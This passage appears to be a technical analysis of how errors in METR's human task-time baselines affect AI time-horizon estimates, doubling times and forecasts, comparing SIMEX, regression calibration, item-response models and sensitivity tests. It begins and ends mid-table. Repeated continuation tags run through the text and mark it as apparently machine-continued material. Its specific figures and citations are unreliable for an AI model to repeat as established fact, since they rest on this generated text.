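| 16 hours | 8.2 hours | 10.6 hours | 12.9 hours | 14.3 hours |

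The proper test would be to fit curves to calibrated times for all 228 tasks. As a shortcut, the bell-curve formula gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 8.2 hours, compared with 7.6 from SIMEX. The 80% horizon also requires correcting for the Berkson error that remains in the calibrated values. This correction steepens the slope from the published 0.59 to 0.71 and gives an 80% horizon of 71 minutes, compared with METR's 76. The two methods agree fairly well, but they use the same noise figures, so an error in those figures would affect both results.

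In *Simulation Extrapolation*, Carroll, Ruppert and colleagues recommend regression calibration when the expected true value can be estimated reasonably well, and SIMEX when the process that produces the errors can be simulated. METR can easily simulate its noise, but the expected true values are harder to estimate because they depend on how the true lengths are distributed near the top of the suite. In the table, an eight-hour estimate becomes 4.7 hours. If the true times are instead spread evenly up to 30 hours, the right value is about 6.5 hours.

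In other respects regression calibration does better. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Random Measurement Error using Regression Calibration and Simulation-Extrapolation*, compared the two methods on simulated medical data where they knew the true answer. The median bias was 1.4% for regression calibration and −12.8% for SIMEX, which corrected too little. On real blood pressure readings, the two methods gave identical corrected effects with a reliability ratio of 0.95. With a ratio of 0.6, regression calibration raised the estimated effect on a marker of kidney function from 1.18 to 2.04, while SIMEX raised it only to 1.67.

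These results are fairly reassuring about METR's use of SIMEX. In the simulations, SIMEX was biased only when the reliability ratio was below 0.8, and the ratio for METR's longer tasks is about 0.87. However, Nab and Groenwold studied straight-line models and gave both methods the correct noise variance, which METR doesn't have. When the variance is uncertain, they advise repeating the correction over a range of plausible values. They prefer regression calibration for this because its estimates change smoothly with the assumed variance, whereas in their example SIMEX's random variation was larger than the differences they were trying to see.

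Neither method uses the AIs' results as evidence about the human times. If weak AIs regularly complete a task recorded at six hours, the task may well take humans less time than that. Multiple imputation and Bayesian models can use this evidence. In *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling*, Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues (2026) set up a blinded comparison of both with SIMEX and regression calibration.

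### What the corrections do to the trend

METR corrected the horizons of individual AIs but not the trend, so the figures here are calculations from its results. Cutting Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% removes 0.65 doublings. If the first GPT-4's horizon stays the same, the growth between the two AIs falls from 7.7 doublings to 7.0, and the doubling time calculated from them rises by 9%.

A regression line moves less, because it also depends on the other AIs. If only the newest of a dozen evenly spaced AIs needs correcting, the doubling time rises by about 4%, for example from 131 days to 136. With a shared slope, the correction to Opus 4.6 is less than a tenth of a doubling, and the trend barely changes. The previous section's figure of 151 days looks too high, because it assumed that noise stretches the horizons of all AIs since 2023, and METR found that the earlier horizons hardly change.

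The effect on forecasts comes mostly from the change in the current horizon. If the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, lowering its current value by 0.65 doublings delays reaching any fixed threshold by about 85 days. METR's full range of a 0% to 60% reduction in the horizon corresponds to a delay of 0 to 173 days.

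## Can timing error be told apart from tasks that are simply harder for AI?

Timing error can only partly be told apart from tasks being harder for AI. If AIs keep failing a task recorded at one hour, the recorded time may be too short, or the task may really take people an hour and be unusually hard for AI. Repeated timings of the same task can separate these two cases, which look the same when each task has only one averaged time. By METR's figures, timing noise accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in the mismatch between human time and difficulty for AI.

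### One gap, two explanations

A task's difficulty for AI can be expressed as a length of time. Let d be the length an ordinary task would need for AIs to find it equally hard. If a task recorded at one hour gives AIs as much trouble as an ordinary five-hour task, d is five hours. As before, t is the recorded time, τ the true time and u the timing error. If x is the task's extra difficulty for AI, then

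log t = log τ + u and log d = log τ + x

Subtracting one from the other gives

log d − log t = x − u

We can estimate d from the results of many AIs and take t from METR's records, but these two values give us only the difference between x and u. In the example, the task may truly take five hours and be as hard for AI as a typical five-hour task, or it may take one hour and be just as hard, or its true time may be anywhere in between.

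Running the AIs more times on each task doesn't separate timing error from extra difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, all of an AI's runs on a task ended the same way. If the chance of success depended only on the recorded time, the figure would be about 60%. Tasks of the same recorded length therefore differ a lot in how hard they are for AIs. But an AI could fail all eight runs of a "one-hour" task either because the task actually takes people ten hours or because it takes them one hour but contains something AIs can't handle. Zhao (2026) shows formally in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, without further assumptions, the size of the timing error can't be worked out from recorded times and AI results alone, so estimating it requires other information.

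Some tasks really are harder for AI than their length suggests. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer-use tasks, two annotators timed each task. AI agents had difficulty with 76% of the tasks above two hours, but also with 44% of those below 30 minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the difficulty of the short tasks to their perceptual and interactive demands.

Only the timing error should be removed, because a horizon is meant to describe an AI's success on tasks of a given length, including those that are unusually hard for it. If an analyst treated every surprising failure as a timing error and lengthened that task's human time, the times would agree with the AIs' results by construction. The fitted curves would become steeper and the 80% horizons longer, even though no AI had completed any additional tasks.

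### What repeated timings add

When two people time the same task, its difficulty for AI is the same in both cases. Any disagreement between their times is therefore timing noise. METR's two noise figures, 0.78 for a baseline and 1.05 for an estimate, come from comparisons of this kind, so they contain no AI difficulty. If V_x is the variance of the extra difficulty, a group of tasks with n baselines each should show

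variance of (log d − log t) = V_x + 0.61/n

where 0.61 is the square of 0.78. For tasks with estimates the last term is 1.10. The timing part shrinks as baselines accumulate and the difficulty part doesn't, so comparing tasks with one, two and four baselines would separate them.

This only catches errors on which baseliners differ. If they all lack the same specialist knowledge, the recorded time will be too long and the task will look unusually easy for AI.

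Comparing baselined tasks with estimated ones is less reliable, because the two groups differ in more than how METR got their times. Zhao studied whether an AI's risk of failure per minute of human time rises or falls during a task. On all TH1.1 tasks, the intervals for nine of ten frontier AIs were evidence against a constant or falling risk, but on the baselined tasks alone, this was true for none of the ten. Zhao gives timing error and a different mix of tasks as possible reasons, but could not tell which was responsible. Sample size probably matters too, since the estimated tasks alone also gave no such evidence for any of six AIs.

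METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the March note that applied SIMEX, calls human time a very imperfect proxy for how hard a task is for AI. One of the changes it lists as unexplored is a model that treats the two separately.

### Moss's item-response model

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, had already fitted a model of that kind to the TH1.1 data. It comes from educational testing, where students differ in ability and exam questions in difficulty:

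p = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the AI's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. METR gives each AI its own slope, whereas Moss gives one to each task. Moss also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty:

b = b₀ + κ log t + random part

Moss estimates each AI's ability and the trend in ability over release dates together, so uncertainty about the abilities carries over into the growth rate.

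With exponential growth, Moss gets a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. In days that is 131, the same as METR's own figure for TH1.1, with a somewhat narrower interval of about 113 to 155. (Three other shapes of trend fitted the data about equally well, but they have no constant doubling time.)

Moss warns that the interval is too narrow because the model treats human times as known. He thinks this could matter a lot and could also affect the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that horizon intervals widened by 14%, so the effect may be more modest.

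The random part of the difficulty is large. According to Moss, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as a task 4.7 times longer. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23. But this spread includes both x and u, which the model can't separate because it has only one recorded time per task.

METR's noise figures can be used to estimate how much of the spread is timing error. One standard deviation of the spread is a factor of 4.7, or 1.55 in natural logs, which gives a variance of 2.40. Timing noise has an average variance of 0.45 over the whole suite, if the SWAA times are exact. If timing noise and difficulty are independent, real differences in difficulty account for the remaining 1.95, or 81% of the total. Even with perfect human times, one standard deviation of difficulty would correspond to a factor of 4.0.

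The same figures give a best guess of how much timing error there is in a single task. Suppose a task is recorded at one hour but is as hard for AIs as an ordinary 4.7-hour task. The share of that gap likely to be timing error depends on where the recorded time came from.

| Basis of the one-hour record | Share of the gap due to timing | Best guess of the true time |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 36% | 1h 45m |
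| 1 baseline | 24% | 1h 27m |
| 2 baselines | 14% | 1h 14m |
| 4 baselines | 7% | 1h 7m |

Each share is the timing variance divided by the sum of the timing variance and 1.95. This assumes that the AIs' results reflect the difficulty exactly and that longer and shorter true times were equally likely beforehand. Even when the human time is an estimate, most of the gap is more likely due to the task being hard for AI.

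A full Bayesian model would do this for all tasks at once. Moss suggests treating each task's true time as an unknown to be estimated from the baselines. The *Bayesian measurement error model* section of the documentation for Stan, the software Moss used, describes this as treating the true values as missing data. The model still needs a noise level. Moss notes that with one averaged time per task, the data would provide little information about that level, so the results would mostly reflect the analyst's prior assumptions.

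A data science student later commented on the post that they had built this timing layer from METR's individual baseline records. The Weibull distribution Moss had suggested for the human times fitted worse than the lognormal. A Student's t distribution, which allows more extreme values, fitted better than either. So METR's lognormal noise model probably understates how often a baseline is badly wrong, especially on the slow side.

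The student also raised the assumed error of the estimates from 0.8 to 1.25 and found that the results changed little. This is plausible because the change adds only about 0.27 to a total variance of 2.40.

### Typical tasks and random tasks

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. Moss's "typical" horizon is the length at which an AI has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. His "marginal" horizon is the length at which the AI succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length. The two are equal at 50%, but at 80% the marginal horizon is shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than unusually easy ones raise it.

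| AI | METR's 80% horizon | Moss, typical task | Moss, random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 minutes | 21 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 minutes | 110 minutes | 5 minutes |

Moss thinks the random-task horizon is the one that matters in practice, since users don't know in advance which tasks are hard for AI. Using it instead of the typical-task horizon changes the level but not the growth rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons differ by a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings. At 4.3 months per doubling, that is 20 months. In Moss's exponential forecast, the 80% horizon reaches one month of work in February 2029 for typical tasks and in October 2030 for random ones, also 20 months apart.

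Moss at first wrote that METR's figures were roughly of the typical kind and so overstated what AIs can do reliably. Kwa, the lead author of METR's original study, replied under the post that they are closer to the random kind. The fitted curve near one hour uses every run on every task of about that length, easy or hard, and METR never calculates an average difficulty. Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March note, agreed. If a model has no separate term for differences in difficulty, those differences affect the slope of its curve.

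Moss accepted that METR's figure isn't the typical-task figure but doubted that it was the random-task one, which in his view requires averaging over the spread explicitly. Kwa and Barry seem to have the better argument, because a curve fitted to all runs at a given length estimates the average success rate at that length, which is how the random-task figure is defined. The logistic shape may fit that average badly, but this is a separate problem.

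Kwa also expected that accounting for timing noise would raise the 80% horizon from METR's value to the true random-task value. Accounting for differences in difficulty as well would raise it further, to the typical-task value, but METR wants to stop before that step. By this reasoning, the random-task horizon of Opus 4.5 should be somewhat above 42 minutes, but Moss estimates five minutes.

Barry explains this by the single spread Moss uses for all tasks, which makes errors in the estimated times count as differences in difficulty. Barry had built a Bayesian model that handled baselined and estimated tasks separately and defined horizons by baselined times only. On TH1 data, its 80% horizons for the best recent AIs were about twice METR's. Barry thought data selection explained some of the increase, since the 50% horizons were often higher too. At the time, he recalled hearing that only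 60% of estimates were within a factor of three of the baselines. METR's later figure of 1.05 implies about 70%.

Estimation errors would contribute to the disagreement but look too small to explain it. Removing all the timing noise that METR measured would shrink the spread only from a factor of 4.7 to 4.0. Even a spread of 4.7 can't produce a 26-fold gap by itself. Suppose an AI always completes tasks below its ability and always fails those above. The length at which it completes 80% of tasks would then be 0.84 standard deviations below its 50% horizon, or shorter by a factor of 4.7^0.84 = 3.7. With a more gradual success curve, the gap between typical and random tasks is even smaller.

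The rest of the gap probably comes from discrimination, which varies between tasks in Moss's model. Barry mentions this variation as something else such a model has to average over. On a task with very low discrimination, even a much stronger AI succeeds only a little more than half the time, so a few such tasks can keep the average success rate below 80% at almost any task length. If discrimination does explain the rest of the gap, the five-minute figure depends more on how Moss modelled it than on errors in human times.

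### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Moss assumed that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, whereas Nguyen and Fithian fitted the flexible curve described earlier. In their main model, a task's difficulty is the curve's value at the task's human time, plus a random term for the task's family and another for the task itself.

The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. On all 12 measures, the model with this curve predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version with a shared slope. Much of the improvement in prediction came from AIs of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons lie between 2 and 15 minutes.

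Nguyen and Fithian list accurate human times among the requirements for a meaningful horizon, but they assume that METR's times are accurate. Their curve therefore can't show whether the flat stretch comes from the tasks or from errors in the human times.

A systematic error is unlikely to explain all of it. If it did, tasks recorded at 2 and 30 minutes would have almost the same true length, so the error would have to change by a factor of 15 within this short range. Even in the SWE-bench ratings, which were guesses, the error changed by less than a factor of eight.

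Random noise could reduce the slope more, but only if the true lengths cluster. Suppose many tasks really take about eight minutes and few take slightly more or less. Noise would spread out the recorded times of the eight-minute tasks, though all of them would be equally hard for AI. Recorded times spread evenly from 2 to 30 minutes have a variance of 0.61 in natural logs. The noise left after averaging two or three baselines has a variance of 0.30 or 0.20, so it could reduce the slope by a third to a half, but not to nearly zero. If the true lengths were evenly spread, as in the earlier calculation, noise would hardly change the slope here.

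A fixed overhead for reading instructions and submitting answers brings the recorded times of short tasks closer together in ratio, so difficulty should rise more steeply with recorded time. But overhead that differs between tasks makes difficulty rise less steeply. With overhead shares like those Kwa and colleagues saw, two tasks with four minutes of actual work could have recorded times of 5 and 16 minutes, yet they may be equally hard for an AI that reads the instructions in seconds. Repeated baselines wouldn't reveal this error, because everyone who attempts the task has to read the same instructions.

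Varying overhead is thus the most plausible contribution from timing, and it would matter most in this range, but it probably doesn't explain the whole stretch. METR could check by refitting the curve to tasks with at least three baselines, counting only the time people spent on the work itself.

This check isn't possible for the longest tasks, because most of them have no successful human baselines. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the line need not stay straight for tasks longer than those in the current suite. If it bent there, we couldn't tell from estimated times alone whether the cause was the tasks' difficulty for AI or errors in the estimates.

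### From ability scores to hours

Item-response models also give each AI an ability score, which depends mainly on which tasks it completes. If every human time were doubled, the AIs would keep the same ranking and the same relative distances on the ability scale. Human times are needed mainly to convert ability into hours:

log2 h = A + B × ability

Uniform error changes A, which changes the level of all the horizons. Length-dependent error that follows a power law multiplies B by γ, which changes the doubling time.

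The near-perfect match between Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled ability scores and METR's horizons supports the shape of METR's trend, meaning the relative distances between AIs. It doesn't show whether the horizons or the doubling time are right, because Nguyen and Fithian chose A and B to fit METR's horizons. If METR's times had exaggerated every ratio between long and short tasks, a larger B would have fitted just as well. The scores also depend partly on the human times, because the model uses those times to help estimate difficulty.

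*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated task difficulties from AI results alone, across METR's tasks and several other benchmarks. For METR's 170 original tasks, the relationship between difficulty and the log of human time was close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.81, and each unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in human time. If log task lengths are spread evenly from one second to 30 hours, the unexplained 19% of the variance means that human times typically differ from the fitted line by a factor of 4.3, similar to Moss's 4.7.

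By this method, the 50% horizon doubles about every six months. Liu and colleagues describe the result as an independent reproduction of METR's trend, which is fair for the exponential shape. But the hours come from METR's human times, so any systematic error in those times carries over. AI estimates could not easily replace them. When Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate human times from task descriptions, both overestimated the times for a set of hacking challenges. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates for short and long problems were too close together, which corresponds to a γ below one.

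The six-month figure also depends on whether the scatter between human time and difficulty comes from timing error or from real differences in how hard tasks are for AI. Liu and colleagues predicted log human time from difficulty, while METR's fit in effect predicts difficulty from log human time. If all the scatter were classical timing error, Liu and colleagues' conversion would be right, because noise in the outcome of a regression doesn't bias its slope. If it all came from real differences in difficulty, their conversion would compress the time scale, and predicting difficulty from human time would give the right 50% horizons.

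With an R² of 0.81, the two conversions differ by a factor of 1/0.81 = 1.23. The doubling time would be six months if timing error caused all the scatter and 4.9 months if real differences in difficulty caused it all. With the amount of timing noise METR measured, it would be about five months.

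## Do the headline doubling times survive sensitivity analysis?

The doubling time changes little in the published sensitivity analyses of METR's data. In the most thorough analysis, it changes by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves change by up to a factor of 2.3. But researchers have mostly tested random errors and errors that affect all tasks alike. They have done much less testing of errors that grow with task length, which would distort the trend more.

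### Random errors and the date of one-month AI

Kwa and colleagues tested how timing noise affects their forecast of when AI will reach a time horizon of one work month (167 hours). In each of 10,000 rounds, they multiplied every task's human time by a random factor based on how much baseliners' times differ, then recalculated the date. For comparison, they also resampled the tasks, the AIs' runs and the AIs themselves, and varied the fit's weights and regularisation. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. METR later described the impact of baseline noise as minimal.

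A rough calculation gives a similar result. As estimated earlier, independent timing errors change a typical horizon by about 8%. If the errors for the oldest and newest AIs are independent, the date when a line through those two points reaches 167 hours has a standard deviation of about six weeks. Timing noise alone would give an 80% interval for that date less than four months wide.

The added noise also shifts the forecast date on average, because it stretches the scale. According to the bell-curve formula, noise of 0.78 on every task brings the forecast forward by nearly four months. The real shift was probably smaller, because tasks are spread fairly evenly and 2025 horizons were well below the longest tasks.

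The choice of period matters much more. If progress follows the trend of 2024 and 2025 instead of the trend since 2019, the forecast moves from mid-2029 to around 2027. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in that faster trend, which was based on seven AIs. They attributed most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to whether results on these tasks carry over to real work.

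Their test also covered only the AIs available at the time. The best, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes, while the longest tasks took 30 hours. METR has since found that the results become more sensitive to analysis choices as AIs' horizons approach the length of the longest tasks. For example, the trend hardly changed when Kwa and colleagues varied the regularisation in 2025, but a year later, removing it lowered recent AIs' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Timing noise has also become more important, as METR's SIMEX correction for Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

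### The fastest and the slowest baseliner

For tasks with at least two baselines, Kwa and colleagues also replaced the average baseline with the fastest one, and then with the slowest. In a separate check, they used only baseliners whose abilities they were very confident in. They concluded that their results were largely robust to these and other changes.

METR's noise figure of 0.78 shows how much the fastest and slowest times should differ from the average.

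| Successful baselines | Fastest ÷ geometric mean | Slowest ÷ geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 2.23 |

With three baselines per task, using the fastest time for each task would roughly halve all horizons, and using the slowest would roughly double them. The doubling time would stay the same because every horizon would change by the same factor.

The doubling time changes if short tasks have more baselines than long ones. METR timed each SWAA task three or four times, whereas many long tasks have few successful attempts. Suppose the shortest tasks have four baselines and the longest have two. Using the fastest times then shortens the shortest tasks by a factor of 2.2 and the longest by only 1.55, which widens the gap between them by a factor of 1.44. Over a 10,000-fold range of lengths, this would make the doubling time about 4% shorter, while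 using the slowest times would make it about 4% longer.

These checks are a weak test of Witkin's objection that real experts might be much faster on long tasks, because the fastest of three random baseliners is, on average, faster than only three quarters of the pool. The checks also exclude all tasks with estimated times, so they can't detect errors in the estimates.

### ErnestScribbler's reanalysis

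ErnestScribbler published a more complete test, with its code, on November 29, 2026. The test covers uncertainty from having few attempts per task, from failed attempts, and from tasks nobody completed.

The sensitivity analysis replaces each task's single human time with a range of plausible times. The range is narrow for a task with many successful baselines and wide for one with a single success or only a guess. This uncertainty carries through the curve fits to the horizons, and then to the doubling time.

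Survival analysis is one way to include the failed attempts. In the earlier example, two baseliners finish a task in one and two hours, so METR records 1.4 hours. Suppose a third gives up after six hours. If people's times have METR's standard deviation of 0.78, the most likely human time rises to 2.6 hours. If the third person gives up after only 30 minutes, the estimate rises only to 1.5 hours, because most people would still be working then.

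This method assumes that people's reasons for quitting are unrelated to how much work they have left. That fits people who quit out of boredom better than people who quit because the solution is still hours away, since the second group would have needed longer than the method assumes.

ErnestScribbler found changes of less than 10% in the doubling time, which amount to less than 20 days on METR's trend since 2019. METR's interval for that trend runs from 17% below the estimate to 14% above it, so the choice of tasks and random variation between runs probably matter more than the timing errors in these tests.

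The horizons were less stable. Their intervals widened by 14%, but this makes little practical difference for the newest AIs, whose intervals are already very wide. For example, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Widening it by 14% on a log scale gives 4.4 to 79 hours.

If horizons double every 196 days, the systematic error of a factor of 2.3 would shift the date they reach any fixed threshold by almost eight months. Counting failed attempts, which made horizons 28–47% longer, would make that date 70 to 109 days earlier.

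A uniform error in task times can't change the doubling time, so a harder test is an error that is absent for the shortest tasks and grows to a factor of 2.3 for the longest. By the power-law formula, this would change the doubling time by 9% if task lengths span a 10,000-fold range, but by 18% if they span only a hundredfold range.

### The bias that the public data can't reveal

If stronger baseliners worked on the harder tasks, METR's trend would understate how fast time horizons are growing. The reanalysis could not test this, so ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data.

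Data on who attempted which task would help, because some people attempted several. Suppose Ann finishes a short task in 10 minutes and a medium one in 40, while Ben finishes the same medium task in 20 minutes and a long one in 120. METR would record the three tasks at 10, 28 and 120 minutes, so the long task appears 12 times as long as the short one. But Ben was twice as fast as Ann on the task they shared, so Ann would probably need about 240 minutes for the long task, which is 24 times as long as she took on the short one.

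A regression can make this comparison for all baseliners at once by giving each task a length and each person a speed:

log time = task length + person's slowness + noise

The comparison works only if enough people each attempted tasks of different lengths. If two people share only one task, their times are weak evidence of who is faster, because one of them may have had a good day. If one group did all the short tasks and another did all the long ones, the regression couldn't separate the groups' speeds from the lengths of the tasks.

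This bias could be as large as any effect in the reanalysis. For the true doubling time to be 10% shorter than the measured one, people who did the longest tasks would have to be 2.5 times as fast as people who did the shortest. The typical spread between people is almost that large, a factor of 2.3. If task lengths covered a hundredfold range, a factor of 1.6 would be enough.

This could happen even if METR assigned tasks at random instead of matching people to them, because the people who finish the hardest tasks might mostly be the stronger baseliners, and METR counts only those who finish. Including failed attempts corrects for some of this, but not for differences in who received which task.

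### Using only measured times

*Think Fast*, a June 2026 study of tasks that AIs do without written reasoning, is a contrary case. Restricting the data to tasks with measured human times lowered most horizons and lengthened the doubling time, though the intervals were wide.

If dropping the estimated tasks lowers an AI's horizon, the AI probably did better on them than its curve would predict from their recorded lengths. One possible reason is that the estimates were too long. When an AI completes a one-hour task that someone estimated at four hours, the fit counts it as a success at four hours. If the estimates are too long mainly for long tasks, they also exaggerate the gap between short and long tasks, which makes growth look too fast. Dropping the estimated tasks would then lengthen the doubling time, as it did in this study.

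But the estimated tasks might also be unusually easy for AIs. Restricting the data changes both the human times and the selection of tasks, so it can't separate these explanations. It also leaves fewer tasks, which makes chance differences larger.

A better test would change the human times and keep the tasks the same. METR could take the tasks that have both an estimate and successful baselines and fit the AIs' curves to them twice, once with the estimates and once with the baselines. The AIs' results would be identical in both fits, so any difference in the horizons or the doubling time would come from the human times. The test would still not cover the tasks that nobody completed, where the estimates may be worst.

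Restricting METR's newest results to tasks with measured human times would leave very little data. It would remove 26 of the 31 TH1.1 tasks that take eight hours or more.

### Comparing AIs with people's success rates

Human performance matters even more when the horizon is defined by comparison with humans. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines an AI's horizon as the longest task length at which the AI is more reliable than METR's baseliners, which is where the AI's success curve crosses the human one. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

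If people have a 50% horizon h_H and a slope β_H, the curves cross at a length t* given by

log t* = (β log h − β_H log h_H)/(β − β_H)

Human success rates fall more slowly with task length than a typical AI's, so AIs do better on short tasks and people do better on long ones. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours, but it outperforms the baseliners on tasks of up to 4.5 hours, at which point both would succeed about 36% of the time. This calculation uses a human 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a human success rate of 22% at 16 hours.

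The formula also explains why this horizon grows so fast. If the AIs all have the same slope, the doubling time of the crossover is

T* = T(1 − β_H/β)

With METR's human data and GPT-5's slope, T* is 39% of T, or 2.6 months. The published figure is even shorter, probably because newer AIs have shallower curves, which are closer to the human curve.

The analyst also considered stronger baseliners, who succeed on 50% or 80% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. The table shows the results of the two formulas for these cases, with the human success rate on one-minute tasks unchanged. The last column gives the analyst's own projections of when AIs will be more reliable than people at every task length.

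| Human success at 16 hours | GPT-5's crossover | Doubling time | AIs ahead at all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (measured) | 4.5 hours | 2.6 months | September 2026 |
| 50% | 38 minutes | 4.1 months | December 2026 |
| 80% | 14 minutes | 5.6 months | April 2027 |

Varying the assumed human success rate changes GPT-5's horizon by a factor of about 20 and the doubling time by a factor of more than two. METR's 50% horizon doesn't depend on this rate, so it stays at 2.3 hours in all three rows.

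The crossover is more sensitive than METR's horizon because it also requires a human success rate on long tasks. METR's eight-hour limit and its pay scheme make the evidence for that rate poor. Errors in the recorded task lengths do not explain the difference. They move or stretch the AI and human curves together, so a systematic error changes the crossover in the same way as METR's horizon.

The measure becomes extremely unstable as an AI's slope approaches the human slope, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Claude Opus 4.5's slope was so close that *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 844,000 years. If the gap between the two slopes were 10% larger, the horizon would be 39 billion minutes.

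The analyst concedes that the crossover horizons are quite sensitive to the baselines, but argues that the date when AIs overtake people on tasks of every length is less so. In the table, that date moves by only seven and a half months. But these projections assume a hyperbolic trend, which rises to infinity on a finite date. The statistical evidence strongly favoured this trend over an exponential one, but the analyst warns that the result depended on which AIs were in the sample.

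The analyst is right that a fixed 50% threshold is a poor definition of human level, since people also fail more often on longer tasks. But METR's baselines can't yet be used to set a better one, because they measure people's willingness to keep working as well as their ability.

### What added noise can tell us

As the discussion of SIMEX explained, adding random errors to human times that already contain errors usually moves the results further from the truth.

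The average shift is still informative. In the bell-curve case, the original noise multiplies the true doubling time by the reliability ratio λ. Adding the same amount of noise again multiplies the measured doubling time by

1/(2 − λ)

| Reliability ratio λ | Original noise shortens the doubling time by | Added noise shortens it by a further |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.87 | 13% | 12% |
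| 0.70 | 30% | 23% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 33% |

If adding as much noise as the task times already contain hardly changes the doubling time, the original noise probably hardly changed it either. This is the best reason to find the 2025 test reassuring. But the true value may lie outside the range of the perturbed results. For example, with λ = 0.5, a true doubling time of 200 days would appear as 100 days in the original data, and the perturbed results would centre on 67 days.

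This argument works only if the added noise resembles the original noise. Kwa and colleagues based the noise they added on the differences between baseliners, so their test probably added too little noise to tasks with estimated times and too much to tasks with several baselines.

Independent random errors also can't represent a bias that many tasks share. If n tasks have errors with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two errors is r, the average error has a standard deviation of

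σ√(r + (1 − r)/n)

With 100 tasks and σ = 0.78, the typical error in the average is a factor of 1.08 if the errors are independent. It rises to 1.29 with a correlation of only 0.1, and to 1.54 with a correlation of 0.3. If all the errors are identical, averaging doesn't help and the factor is 2.2.

Errors in human task times are likely to be somewhat correlated, since one slow baseliner can affect several tasks. Suppose the error grows steadily with task length, from none on the shortest tasks to a factor of 1.3 on the longest. This would change the doubling time by about 3% if task lengths span a 10,000-fold range, and by about 6% if they span a hundredfold range. A test that draws a separate random error for each task will almost never produce this pattern, no matter how many times researchers repeat it.

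### What a sound analysis would include

A sound sensitivity analysis would start from the individual attempts, with an anonymous code for each baseliner. In each round, the analyst would resample people rather than single attempts, so that all of a slow person's times enter or leave the sample together. The analyst would treat failed attempts as unfinished and repeat the analysis under different assumptions about why people quit.

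The analyst would then draw one plausible true time for each task. The draws should adjust very long recorded times downward, as regression calibration does, because those times are probably too long. For tasks with estimated times, the analyst should make one set of draws assuming classical error and another assuming Berkson error. In both sets, estimates by the same person should share part of their error.

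Within each round, the analyst must use the same set of drawn times for every AI. If they draw new times for each AI, errors that should cancel between AIs with similar horizons will look like uncertainty about growth.

Explicit scenarios are a better way to handle errors that depend on task length, since the data contain little information about the size of these errors. For example, the time estimates for the longest tasks could be two or three times too high or too low, with the error starting at tasks of one minute in one version and four hours in another. Other scenarios could vary how fast people work on hard tasks and how long baseliners spend reading instructions.

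For each scenario, the analyst should report the average shift and the spread separately for the 50% and 80% horizons, the doubling times since 2019 and since 2023, and the date the horizon reaches a fixed threshold. The analyst should also run the whole procedure on simulated tasks with known true times to check that it recovers the right doubling time.

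## Could misjudged long tasks create or hide a recent acceleration?

Misjudged long tasks could distort METR's estimates of growth over a year or so, but they are unlikely to have created most of the speed-up since 2024. On TH1.1, horizons doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. Errors in the lengths of long tasks mainly affect the newest AIs, so they change the recent part of the trend while leaving the early part almost unchanged.

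### Most long tasks have no baselines

METR could misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025 if it systematically over- or underestimates the length of its longer tasks, most of which have no baselines. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, raised this objection internally, and Kwa reports it in METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons. Kwa argues in the note that even errors that grow with task length have little effect on the doubling time, because the tasks span a wide range of lengths. Both points can be right, because the wide range limits the effect of errors on the trend since 2019 much more than on the last year of that trend.

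The move to TH1.1 made METR more dependent on estimates of how long tasks take humans. According to METR, 8 of TH1's 14 tasks of eight hours or more had estimated times, compared with 26 of 31 in TH1.1. The extra tasks narrowed the published interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, lowering its upper end from 4.4 to 2.3 times the horizon estimate. But the interval doesn't account for errors in human times, so it would have narrowed just as much if all 26 estimated times were double the true times.

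Estimates are less common among shorter tasks. If 29% of the 228 tasks have estimates, that is about 66 tasks, 40 of which take less than eight hours. There are 131 tasks that take between a minute and eight hours, so about 30% of them have estimates, compared with 84% of longer tasks.

If the errors in the 26 long estimates were independent, their average would typically be off by only about 23%. Cunningham's objection is about an error the estimates share, for example because the experts all imagine someone who makes no wrong turns.

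### Why short periods are fragile

Suppose the recorded growth between two AIs is G doublings, and the newer AI's horizon is too long by a factor d while the older one's is right. The true doubling time is then

T₀ = T · G/(G − log2 d)

The same error matters more when G is small. The table applies the formula to three starting points, all with Claude Opus 4.5 (horizon 320 minutes) as the endpoint.

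| Starting AI | Recorded growth | Doubling time as recorded | If Opus 4.5's true horizon is half as long | If it is twice as long |
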